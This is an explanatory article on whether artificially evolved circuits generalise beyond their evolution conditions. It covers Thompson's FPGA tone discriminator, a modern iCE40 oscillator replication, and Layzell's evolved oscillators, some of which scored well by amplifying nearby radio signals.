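# Can artificially evolved systems work outside the conditions they were evolved in?

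## What does it mean for an evolved system to generalise?

An evolutionary algorithm is a method of automatic design modelled on Darwinian evolution. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one on a task, makes varied copies of the better ones, and repeats until a candidate performs the task well enough. Engineers have used it to produce electronic circuits, antennas, robot controllers and computer programs, sometimes with results that no engineer would have designed. The method requires no theory of why a good design works, only a measurement that separates better candidates from worse ones. That measurement is always made under specific conditions, such as on a certain chip, in a certain room, at a certain temperature. An evolved system generalises to the extent that it also works in cases that were not used to score it.

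### One generation

Most work on evolved circuits uses a genetic algorithm, which Gordon and Bentley describe step by step in *Evolving Hardware*. Each candidate is a string of bits, called its genotype, that specifies a circuit's components and the connections between them. The first population consists of random strings. The algorithm builds each circuit in a simulator or on a reconfigurable chip, feeds it test signals, and scores its output with a rule called the fitness function. It then selects candidates for the next population, commonly by drawing two at random, keeping the one with the higher score, and repeating this until the new population is full. Crossover takes pairs of strings and swaps everything beyond a random point, and mutation flips each bit with a small fixed probability. Often the algorithm also copies the best candidate unchanged, so that it isn't lost to a harmful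 mutation.

In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) ran this cycle on networks of 100 logic elements that had to recognise handwritten digits. Each element is a lookup table, a list of 32 bits that gives its output for every combination of its five inputs, so a network's genotype is 3,200 bits long. In each generation the team loaded 100 candidate networks onto a chip in turn and scored each on a batch of 2,000 digits. They never inspected how a network reached its answers. The best 20 became parents, and the best four also survived unchanged. For every child the algorithm drew two parents at random, took each lookup table whole from one or the other, and then flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0033, or about ten flips per child. Ten thousand generations took several hours.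 Accuracy rose to almost 60 per cent, against about 31 per cent for a random network with a conventionally trained classifier reading its outputs. The team had cut the images down so far that even an ordinary neural network could have reached only about 87 per cent.

### Real chips and simulated ones

The chip in that experiment was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), an array of small logic cells whose functions and connections depend on bits in an on-chip memory. Loading a new string of bits, the bitstream, creates a different physical circuit, whereas the wiring of an ordinary chip is fixed at the factory. Adrian Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216 FPGA at the University of Sussex in the 1990s for the field's best-known experiments. It has 64 rows of 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. No setting of its bits can damage it, as Thompson (1997) pointed out in *An Evolved Circuit,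 Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, so an algorithm can safely try random ones.

Hugo de Garis, an early proponent of evolving hardware, coined the terms extrinsic and intrinsic evolution. Extrinsic evolution tests candidates only in simulation, while intrinsic evolution tests every candidate on real hardware. Simulation is convenient, but a candidate can score well by relying on the simulator's peculiarities. Gordon and Bentley cite John Koza's group, which evolved many analogue circuits in a standard simulator set to exactly 27 °C. The circuits used enormous currents that the simulator permitted, and nobody could build them. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues also objected that simulating their networks would have taken far too long and would probably have missed the nuances of the hardware. Intrinsic evolution avoids these problems, but it tests candidates on one particular piece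 of silicon with its own quirks.

Direct evolution of bitstreams stopped for a long time because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, whose bitstream format was public, and manufacturers moved to encrypted formats, according to Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. Work resumed after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* likewise credits open-source tools for the revival.

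### New inputs and new conditions

*On Evolvable Hardware*, an earlier survey by Gordon and Bentley, distinguishes an evolved circuit's ability to generalise across inputs from its ability to generalise across operating environments. We can write the output of a device as *f*(*x*, *c*), where *x* is the intended input, such as an image of a digit, and *c* is the operating conditions. These include temperature, supply voltage, the individual chip, nearby equipment, and anything else that can affect behaviour without being part of the input. The device should give the right output for every *x* that may arrive and every *c* in its operational envelope, the range of conditions over which it has to work. The fitness function measures behaviour on only a sample of these (*x*, *c*) pairs.

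An evolving system is usually tested on only a tiny sample of its possible inputs. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with eighty input pins, which has 2<sup>80</sup> possible inputs; at a million tests a second, testing them all would take about 38 billion years. Whether a partial test is enough depends on the task. Miller and Thomson, whose experiments the survey reviews, tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers while showing it only part of the 64-row multiplication table. They never got a circuit that was right on the rest, even when they drew a new random part of the table in every generation. They had some success with square roots, but only when the missing rows concerned the least significant digits. Imamura, Foster and Krings suggested that this is because every row of a multiplication table carries as much information as any other, whereas real-world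 data such as images are highly redundant, so the cases in a sample provide a good deal of information about the cases outside it.

The same reasoning applies to conditions. Tests at 20 °C and 30 °C are informative about 25 °C only if the circuit's behaviour changes smoothly in between. But success with new inputs is no evidence of success in new conditions. A network might classify every new digit correctly and still fail when the room warms up. The digit recognisers were evolved on thousands of different images but only in the laboratory's ambient conditions, and Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no tests of a finished network on a second board or at another temperature.

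### Between the training conditions, and beyond them

"Works in new conditions" is still too vague. Suppose an algorithm scores its candidates at 10, 20 and 30 °C, the training conditions. The minimum requirement is that the winner work at all three temperatures, which isn't guaranteed, since a candidate can win on its average score and still fail at one of them. A harder requirement is that it work at 25 °C, which wasn't used in training but lies within the training range. Working at 45 °C, outside that range, is harder still.

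The most careful vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) speaks of interpolation when all the test conditions fall within the limits of the training conditions, and of extrapolation when all of them fall outside. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a generalisation gap:

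gap = (average score in the training conditions) − (average score in the test conditions)

A small gap is not enough by itself. According to the survey, a program that acts at random tends to have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. So a report that an evolved circuit "loses nothing" on a new chip means little without its score on the original chip.

Interpolation is harder to distinguish from extrapolation when more than one condition varies. An experimenter might vary the temperature at normal voltage, and the voltage at normal temperature, but never both together. A fairly hot chip on a fairly low voltage is then a new combination of familiar values. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation and treats it as a separate test, because nothing in training showed that the two factors can vary independently. The distinction is also harder to apply to individual chips,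 because they have no natural order, so no chip lies halfway between two others. An experimenter can still hold some chips back for testing. A spare chip from the same production line then corresponds roughly to a temperature within the training range, and a chip from another factory, or of another model, to one outside that range.

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. One version kept the physical parameters fixed, another drew them at random from a range around the usual values, and the third drew them from more extreme ranges on either side. Extrapolation to the extreme version proved harder than interpolation. Ordinary algorithms trained on the random version interpolated fairly well, and on the whole they did better than two schemes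 designed specifically to improve generalisation. These programs learned by reinforcement rather than evolution, so the size of the effect may differ in evolved circuits.

### How engineers avoid the problem

Human designers cannot test a circuit in every condition either, and they mostly do not try. They rely on rules that make most conditions irrelevant.

A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, with a gain so high that its output quickly reaches one of two extremes, which the designer treats as 0 and 1. While the gate is switching, the voltage passes through intermediate values and may produce brief false pulses. How long this lasts depends on the chip, the temperature and the power supply. Digital design keeps this from affecting the result by making each part of the circuit wait, usually for a clock that ticks at regular intervals. No part acts on another's output until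 the tick, by which time every output has settled. If the slowest path through a circuit takes 60 nanoseconds and the clock allows 100, then on a chip that is 6 per cent slower the path takes about 64 and the circuit still gives the same answer.

Variation of about that size is ordinary. Whitley and colleagues built a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of logic blocks that trigger one another in turn without a clock, and loaded it onto four FPGAs of the same model in the same room. It ran at 9.50, 9.91, 9.54 and 9.37 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. A clocked design would have hidden this difference, but it directly affects a design that relies on the exact speed of its gates.

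Finally, conventional design relies on the chip manufacturer's guarantee that the gates will behave as ideal logic gates over a stated range of conditions, as long as the designer respects the timing limits. Gordon and Bentley observe that generality then follows by deduction. If the logic is correct and the guarantee holds, the circuit will work on every such chip throughout that range, even at temperatures where nobody has tested it. The guarantee does not cover conditions outside the range, so conventional engineering does not solve extrapolation, but designers know in advance where the safe region ends.

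An evolutionary algorithm can work under the same rules. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved circuits for a small programmable chip. The chip wore out after about ten thousand rewrites, so they had to test the circuits in simulation. They did not allow the genotype to encode feedback. As a result, no circuit the algorithm could produce depended on the timing of its gates, and any circuit that worked in the simulator would work on any chip of that type under standard conditions.

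### Why some researchers dropped the rules

*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) argues that design rules force a circuit to suppress whatever the designer's model leaves out, which prevents it from using most of what transistors can do. Designers accept this loss because nobody can work out on paper how hundreds of interacting analogue components will behave. An algorithm that only measures results doesn't need to predict that behaviour, so it can search among circuits with no clock, no modules and feedback everywhere. Some of these might do a job with far fewer parts.

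Thompson and colleagues' demonstration was a controller for a two-wheeled robot that had to use two sonars to stay away from the walls of a small room. A conventional design would have a timer for each sonar, a central clocked controller, and a pulse generator for each motor. They instead fed the raw sonar echoes directly into a small memory chip and drove the motors directly from its outputs. The genotype set the contents of the memory, the speed of a clock, and whether each signal had to wait for the clock. After 35 generations, the robot avoided walls well both in the partly simulated arena where its controller evolved and in a real room. Analysis showed that one of the evolved controllers used 32 bits of memory and three one-bit storage elements, not counting the circuit that generated the clock. It is harder to say how much a human design would have needed, since the evolved controller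 wasn't compared with one. Thompson later conceded, of another circuit, that claims of this sort are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The other attraction, besides small size, is access to designs that people would not think of or could not analyse. Gordon and Bentley's handbook chapter describes antennas that Derek Linden evolved on a real array of wires and magnetic switches. The antennas used interactions between the switches' fields that were too complex for a designer to control. On a smaller scale, one of the FPGA networks of Norman-Tenazas and colleagues evolved to repeat a stream of bits with a delay of three steps, although it had no memory component. It held the bits in the chip's stray capacitance and signal delays, which digital design is meant to hide.

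Those properties also differ from chip to chip and drift with temperature. In an earlier simulation, Thompson and colleagues evolved a network of up to 100 logic gates, each with its own fixed random delay of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds, to oscillate at 1 kHz, far slower than any of its gates. By generation 40 the best network was producing regular pulses at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower than the best of the random networks at the start. They then drew new random delays from the same range and left the wiring unchanged. The network became no better than a random one, so the evolved behaviour depended on the particular delays it had evolved with.

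They expected real chips to behave the same way, with evolution free to use every physical detail of the silicon, and they proposed varying any detail a circuit must tolerate during scoring. Thompson's tone discriminator, a circuit that tells two audio frequencies apart, was the first direct trial of unconstrained evolution on a real FPGA.

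## How did an evolved circuit come to depend on one chip and a narrow range of temperature?

Thompson's circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its single output had to stay at +5 volts during one tone and at 0 volts during the other. Thompson meant this as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing rather than a product, though such a circuit could in principle decode data sent over a telephone line as two alternating tones.

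The task is trivial with a clock to time each cycle of the input, or with a resistor and a capacitor to filter out one of the frequencies. Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no components outside the chip. It had only 100 logic cells, each of which passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds. One cycle of the slower tone lasts about a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought that cells this fast could not distinguish such slow tones.

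### The experiment

In 1996 the XC6216 was not yet on sale, so Thompson used a test version. He confined evolution to a 10 by 10 corner of the array, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each cell can compute any logical function of two signals, or use one signal to choose between two others. On each of its four sides, it sends out either its own result or a signal that came in from another side, so it can compute one thing while other signals pass through it. Eighteen bits configure each cell, and the genotype was the 1,800 bits for the whole corner.

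The algorithm started with 50 random circuits. Each generation, it kept the best circuit unchanged and bred 49 new ones from parents picked by rank, so that the top circuit averaged twice as many offspring as one in the middle. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype.

To score a circuit, the computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in an order that it reshuffled every time. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, took one reading per tone. The fitness function was:

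fitness = 1/10 × | *k*<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

Apart from the constants, this is the difference between the circuit's average output voltage during one tone and its average during the other. The vertical bars mean only the size of the difference counts, so it doesn't matter which tone produces the higher voltage.

Thompson set the constants, 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, so that a circuit that merely wires its input to its output would score zero. They differ by less than 1 per cent, but that small correction was essential. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two square waves, so without the correction this useless circuit scored slightly above zero, and evolution could not get past it. Thompson had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical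 0 and 1, but that failed because evolution depended on a score that rose with very small improvements. A score based on average voltage does, and it also rises with any slight physical effect that separates the two averages, whether or not a chip designer intended that effect.

### From random circuits to a clean output

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The highest-scoring one held its output at +5 volts whatever the input, and it came first because of measurement noise.

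By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. It also added a ripple during the high half of each cycle. The ripple was too fast to be the chip switching between 0 and 1, so it had to be a small analogue variation just below the normal high voltage. By generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional dips, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. At generation 1,100 the response to the 1 kHz tone was almost perfect.

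Later generations replaced that tidy half-solution with messier circuits that scored better and kept improving. By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with waveforms in between that, in words Thompson used about a later stage, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, which the fitness function permitted, and the only remaining flaw was some rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen, but rare spikes remained until about generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue for roughly another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the result. When the tone changed, its output moved cleanly from one voltage to the other with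 no visible delay.

The whole run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones at five seconds per circuit.

### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

Thompson then looked for the parts of the circuit that affected its output. He traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. To narrow down the rest, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its function at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell frozen and tried another. Freezing any one of a few cells in the top-left corner lowered the score too little for the program to detect, although freezing all of them did noticeable harm. He checked these cells by watching the oscilloscope for stray spikes, for minutes at a time.

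When Thompson could freeze no more cells, 32 were left. Some had no connected path to the output, so on a logic diagram they could have no effect. Freezing most of these changed the circuit's behaviour only slightly. For example, freezing one in the top-left corner caused some unwanted pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. But freezing the function of one cell at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although that function fed none of the cell's neighbours. Two working connections also ran across this cell, and freezing its function left them in place. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells acted on the components next to them through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

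### Other frequencies, other temperatures

The circuit worked well with new inputs. Thompson fed it square waves from 0.625 to 31.25 kHz with the chip's case at 31.2 °C. The output was a steady +5 volts for everything above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for everything below 1.6 kHz. In the band between, it flickered between the two voltages, spending more of its time at 0 as the frequency fell. Both original tones were well outside that band.

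The circuit worked less reliably at new temperatures. During evolution the chip's case had stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, or roughly 26 to 36 °C. Thompson heated the case to 43.0 °C by putting a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. On the hot chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer a steady +5 volts but dropped to 0 for a small fraction of the time. On the cold chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone was affected instead, jumping to +5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

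Temperature had shifted the band of frequencies in which the output flickers. At 31.2 °C the top of the band was at 4.5 kHz. The faster tone suffered at 43.0 °C, so the top must have risen past 10 kHz. In the cold, the bottom of the band must have fallen from 1.6 kHz to about 1 kHz or less. Clocked digital circuits typically work unchanged until they fail abruptly near their thermal limit. Thompson's circuit, however, could measure time only against the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature. It tolerated a change of a few degrees either way because the two tones were far enough apart.

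Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and he thought that nobody could reasonably expect more of it. It partly failed at the two temperatures tested outside that range, one about 3 °C below it and the other about 7 °C above. He measured the response at only three temperatures, so the points at which errors began are unknown. No candidate was tested across the full range during its own five seconds of testing, but the temperature drifted over the weeks of the run, and a line of circuits that failed whenever it drifted would presumably have lost out to its rivals.

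### Moving the circuit

A circuit that relies on slight interactions between neighbouring components might be useless on any other piece of silicon. Thompson raised this question about other chips, but his 1996 test used the same chip. He loaded all 50 circuits of the final population into a different 10 by 10 region and scored them there.

The circuit that had been best in the old region lost about 7 per cent of its score in the new one. The score is a difference between average voltages, so the output was still right most of the time. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region. Thompson let evolution continue there, and it produced a perfect circuit again after only 100 generations. When he moved the new population back to the original region, the circuit that had been best in the new region also lost some of its score, but a different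 member worked perfectly.

The 50 circuits were close relatives by this stage, but they evidently did not all rely on the same details of the silicon. That is encouraging for anyone who can keep a whole population and retest it at each new site, but less so for a manufacturer who wants to copy one finished design onto thousands of chips, because the finished design was the one that lost 7 per cent. Two regions of one chip also probably differ less than two chips do, because they share the same piece of silicon, temperature and power supply. When Thompson later tried the finished circuit on a second chip of the same type, it did worse there too, though he did not say by how much.

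He took the quick recovery as a sign that evolution could find circuits that work everywhere, and proposed to score future candidates on about ten chips at different temperatures.

### What kept the time?

After the 1996 experiment, it was still unclear how the circuit told a slow tone from a fast one. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published an analysis of this in 1999.

The analysis began with a diagram that treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and divided the circuit into three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, in which a gate's output eventually affects its own input. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output regardless of the other. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 whenever either input is 0. Whenever the input tone is in the high half of its cycle, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in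 these two parts settle to fixed values, which they hold until the input drops. Part C, which produces the circuit's output, is a single loop that feeds its own output back to itself after about 9 nanoseconds.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changed only just after the input dropped from high to low. A single isolated pulse was enough to change it, although the circuit had never been tested on isolated pulses during evolution. After one short pulse of 50 microseconds (the high half of a 10 kHz cycle), the output went high. More short pulses left it high, and one long pulse of 500 microseconds (the high half of a 1 kHz cycle) brought it back down. The output reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

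This was very hard to explain. The output depends on how long the pulse lasted, but for nearly all of the pulse nothing in the circuit appears to be happening. Thompson and Layzell were suspicious of their own result and checked it in several ways:

- They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during a pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. Sometimes this upset the circuit or stopped it working, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart, and none showed any activity during a pulse.
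- They built a detector out of two cells of the chip to catch pulses too brief to show up at a pin. It caught nothing in any of the loops.

They also tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation, but it never worked, however much they varied the delays and stray capacitances. A copy they wired up from separate small chips also failed, although it imitated the way the FPGA builds its gates and matched the relative delays. Whatever measured the length of the pulse was present in the FPGA but missing from both the simulation and the copy, so it was not part of the circuit's logic.

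Thompson and Layzell found the best clue by going back to the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits are identical on a logic diagram. The mutations between them made changes such as altering the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

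The two circuits would have scored the same in a logic simulator, but on the real chip one was slightly sensitive to frequency and the other was not. Selection could therefore favour the first, and later generations built on it. This means the circuit already depended on its chip by the time it could first do any part of the task.

The final circuit contains similar oscillations. When a pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on some physical state determined by the pulse's length. Within about 100 nanoseconds, the two oscillations differ enough for parts B and C to turn the difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second stage well and could simulate it. It depends on precise delays in the connections from A to B and C. The unconnected cells fine-tune these delays but do not time the pulse. They all lie on or beside those connections,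 and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as freezing the cells on the chip.

Thompson and Layzell did not identify how the circuit kept time. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit, including tiny circulating pulses and the beating of two frequencies against each other. They also ruled out metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1, and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. They guessed that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

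The temperature tests fit that guess fairly well. On the hot chip, short pulses sometimes got the response meant for long ones, as if the circuit's timing mechanism were running fast. Logic gates generally slow down as they warm up, whereas charge leaks faster through warm silicon. The direction of the shift therefore suggests that the timing depends on leaking charge rather than accumulated gate delays, though it doesn't show where on the chip the charge is.

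An engineer might also worry that a circuit tested for a few seconds at a time would misbehave after days of use. Although the analysis left a mechanism unexplained, it showed that every high half-cycle of the input forces all the gates back to the same fixed state, so a slow drift into a faulty pattern is very unlikely.

### The popular version

Popular retellings of the experiment tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. It worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C and made intermittent errors a few degrees outside it, although a common claim is that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Its measured performance fell by about 7 per cent in another region of the chip and by an unspecified amount on a second chip, but it did not fail completely, as is also commonly claimed.

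Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is more careful about other chips, saying that the circuit "did not work reliably" on them. But it gives the number of working gates as 37 instead of 32, and it describes five disconnected cells, each supposedly needed to tell the tones apart. Thompson found an effect close to that large for only one such cell. The article also names magnetic fields as the most likely link between these cells and the rest, although the 1999 analysis had already traced their influence to signal delays. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, a later account in the trade press, says that such a circuit could work across devices and conditions with some engineering effort. It also notes that physical unclonable functions use small manufacturing differences between chips to give each one a unique identifier.

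The usual conclusion still holds after these corrections. Manufacturers guarantee ordinary digital chips over a much wider range than 10 °C, and a design that loses even a few per cent of its performance on another chip is unsuitable for mass production. But the circuit's measured performance declined gradually as conditions moved away from those it was trained in, and a gradual decline is easier for evolution to improve on than a sudden collapse.

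### A more fragile circuit on a modern chip

A much more recent circuit, which Whitley and colleagues evolved on the Lattice iCE40, did collapse. They wanted to know whether the old sensitivities would reappear on this chip, and used 96 of its logic blocks with no clock. Describing one block fully takes 864 bits, which is too many to search, so they let evolution change only a small part of the description. Each block could take signals from at most two neighbours and apply one logical function to them.

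The task, modelled on an earlier Thompson experiment with a millisecond oscillator, was to produce pulses at a target frequency. A microcontroller counted the pulses for one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between the count and the target. After 70 generations the best circuit had reached a quarter of the maximum score, and five generations later the score jumped to the maximum. An oscilloscope showed that the winning circuit's voltage stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and that its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The irregular spacing didn't lower its score, which depended only on the pulse count.

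The team then loaded the winning circuit onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger signal than on the chip it evolved on. The team's hand-built ring had varied by less than 6 per cent from chip to chip, so ordinary differences between chips were enough to stop the evolved circuit or greatly change its frequency.

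The circuit was just as sensitive to large changes of temperature. When the team heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit gave no proper output for several minutes, until the chip had nearly returned to its normal operating temperature. In both cases the evolved behaviour came back at normal temperature, so the chip was not damaged.

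These results look far worse than Thompson's, but the tests were also much harsher. Thompson tested his circuit about 7 °C above its training range, whereas 62 °C is about 40 °C above room temperature. Nobody knows how the oscillator would have performed at 30 °C. The transfer between chips is more informative because it involved no extreme conditions, but it involved only one evolved circuit, which was unsteady even on its original chip. A different run might have produced a more reliable one. The experiment confirms that circuits evolved on modern chips can depend heavily on one device, but it doesn't show how common that is.

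Whitley and colleagues said in 2021 that they were also working on the tone discriminator. The following year, Clemens Fritzsch, Jorn Hoffmann and Martin Bogdan published a replication on the iCE40 in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*. They mapped Thompson's original chip onto the new one and evolved a circuit that tells the tones apart. Their set-up can reconfigure the chip over 130 times more often than previous approaches. This removes the serious obstacle of slow uploads, which had taken Whitley's team about 3.5 seconds each. Testing every candidate under several conditions requires many more uploads.

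Whitley continued the subject in a doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024). His group's software, *BitstreamEvolution*, is freely available. Its documentation recommends a 1,000 Hz oscillator as the target and lists fitness functions based on pulse counts, on variation in the output voltage, or on both, but none for telling tones apart. The software can also start a run from a saved population instead of a random one, so anyone with two of these cheap boards could repeat Thompson's test of moving circuits between chips and see whether a population contains a circuit that works on the second board even when the best one from the first does not.

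## How did a circuit meant to oscillate become a radio receiver?

A few years after Thompson evolved a tone discriminator that depended on small physical effects inside its chip, his colleague Layzell evolved circuits that depended on equipment elsewhere in the room. He was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal without any input, and half of his runs produced one. But some of the circuits that scored well were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating their own signal. Layzell and a Sussex colleague, Jon Bird, described the experiment in 2002 in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

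### A board built for evolution

Layzell built his own hardware, the evolvable motherboard. He explained in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) that most FPGAs offer only digital cells, and that test equipment cannot reach inside the chip, so a strange circuit is very hard to analyse. His board is a triangular grid of 48 by 48 wires with about 1,500 electronic switches at the crossings. Up to six smaller boards plug into it, carrying the components the experimenter chooses, from single transistors to complete chips. The genotype determines which switches are closed, and therefore how the components are connected. A PC can set the whole board in less than a millisecond.

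Each closed switch acts like a resistor of about 50 ohms and has a little capacitance and inductance, so it can affect how a circuit behaves.

Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors, which are basic amplifying components, for the oscillator, and no capacitors. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, and slower oscillations need a larger capacitor or resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them outside it, which raises the cost. The tone discriminator had already kept time without capacitors, and Layzell wanted to know whether evolution could produce a precise frequency without them too. His target was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds.

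### How the circuits earned their scores

If a computer reads a fast wave too infrequently, the readings can look like those of a slower wave, an error called aliasing. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports evolved FPGA circuits that satisfied their fitness function because aliasing made a multiple of the target frequency look like the target. Layzell prevented this error with a converter that turned the output's frequency into a steady voltage for the computer to read.

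After loading a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle. It then took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart. The whole sample lasted 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The fitness function was:

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) × (*f*<sub>target</sub> − | *f*<sub>target</sub> − *f* |), if *f* is above 60 Hz

fitness = *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or less

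Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, meaning the size of its swings, and *f* is its average frequency. The fraction is the lowest of the 20 frequency readings divided by the highest, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and shrinks as the frequency varies more. The last bracket equals 25,000 when *f* is exactly on target and falls by 1 for every hertz of error in either direction. The constant *k* converts hertz into volts. The converter gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, so *k* is 0.12 volts per kilohertz.

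Layzell used the 60 Hz limit to avoid rewarding a circuit for picking up the faint hum of British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. He had not anticipated the other outside signal that caused the trouble.

The first term, *a*, rewarded any output, even random noise. A loop of digital gates will usually oscillate by itself, but a network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents are already within narrow limits, which random wiring almost never achieves. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and evolution had no oscillating circuits to start from. Amplifying noise is a sensible first step because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back to its input with the right timing, but an amplifier is also a large part of a radio receiver.

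### A worked example

The second term of the fitness function is in volts. If the amplitude is too, five imaginary circuits would score as follows.

| Circuit | Amplitude | Frequency readings | Average frequency | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Very weak amplifier of noise | 0.008 V | none | none | 0 | 0.008 |
| Stronger amplifier of noise | 0.03 V | 5 to 20 kHz | 12 kHz | 0.36 | 0.39 |
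| Amplifier of a steady outside signal | 0.03 V | 23 to 25 kHz | 24 kHz | 2.65 | 2.68 |
| True oscillator | 0.1 V | 24.9 to 25.1 kHz | 25 kHz | 2.98 | 3.08 |

The second circuit gets no frequency reading because the converter responded only to signals above 10 millivolts (0.01 volts). Below that level, selection could act only on amplitude. Circuits that exceeded it could also score for frequency, which was worth much more, and they could get most of that reward by picking up a steady signal from outside. In this example, the receiver scores 87 per cent as much as the true oscillator. Its weak output barely lowers its score, because 70 millivolts of extra amplitude add only 0.07.

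A signal also only had to be steady for 2 milliseconds. If an outside signal jumps to a new frequency 20 times a second, a 2-millisecond sample will contain no jump 24 times out of 25.

### Ten oscillators and some receivers

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

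Some other circuits had high scores but looked wrong on an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays a changing voltage as a graph. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, and that the signals stayed stable long enough for the circuits to earn a good score. They do not say how many circuits did this.

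These receivers were worse than Thompson's tone discriminator, which at least worked under the conditions it evolved in, because they never did their intended job. They evolved anyway because the test was too brief and lenient to tell a steady oscillation from an unsteady one, and because the room had a usable radio signal in the air. A stricter test alone would have exposed them. Layzell's own standard for a successful run, 100 millivolts, excluded all of them, but it was not part of the fitness function. Requiring it from the first generation would have removed the reward for weak signals that got evolution started, so he would have had to introduce it partway through a run.

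### The aerial and the open switch

A radio receiver needs an aerial, in which passing radio waves cause tiny currents. Any of the many copper tracks connecting the switches on the motherboard could have served as one, because they are lengths of metal. A receiver also needs an input with a high impedance, meaning that it draws very little current, because an aerial can supply very little.

The circuits got a very high resistance from an open (switched-off) switch. An open switch is supposed to conduct nothing, but a tiny current leaks through, and Bird and Layzell put the impedance of these switches at 100 million ohms or more. By Ohm's law, a current of one billionth of an ampere produces 0.1 volts across 100 million ohms, but only 0.00000005 volts across a closed switch of 50 ohms. The tracks and the open switch together therefore gave the transistors a voltage large enough to amplify,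 although engineers would not normally count either as a component.

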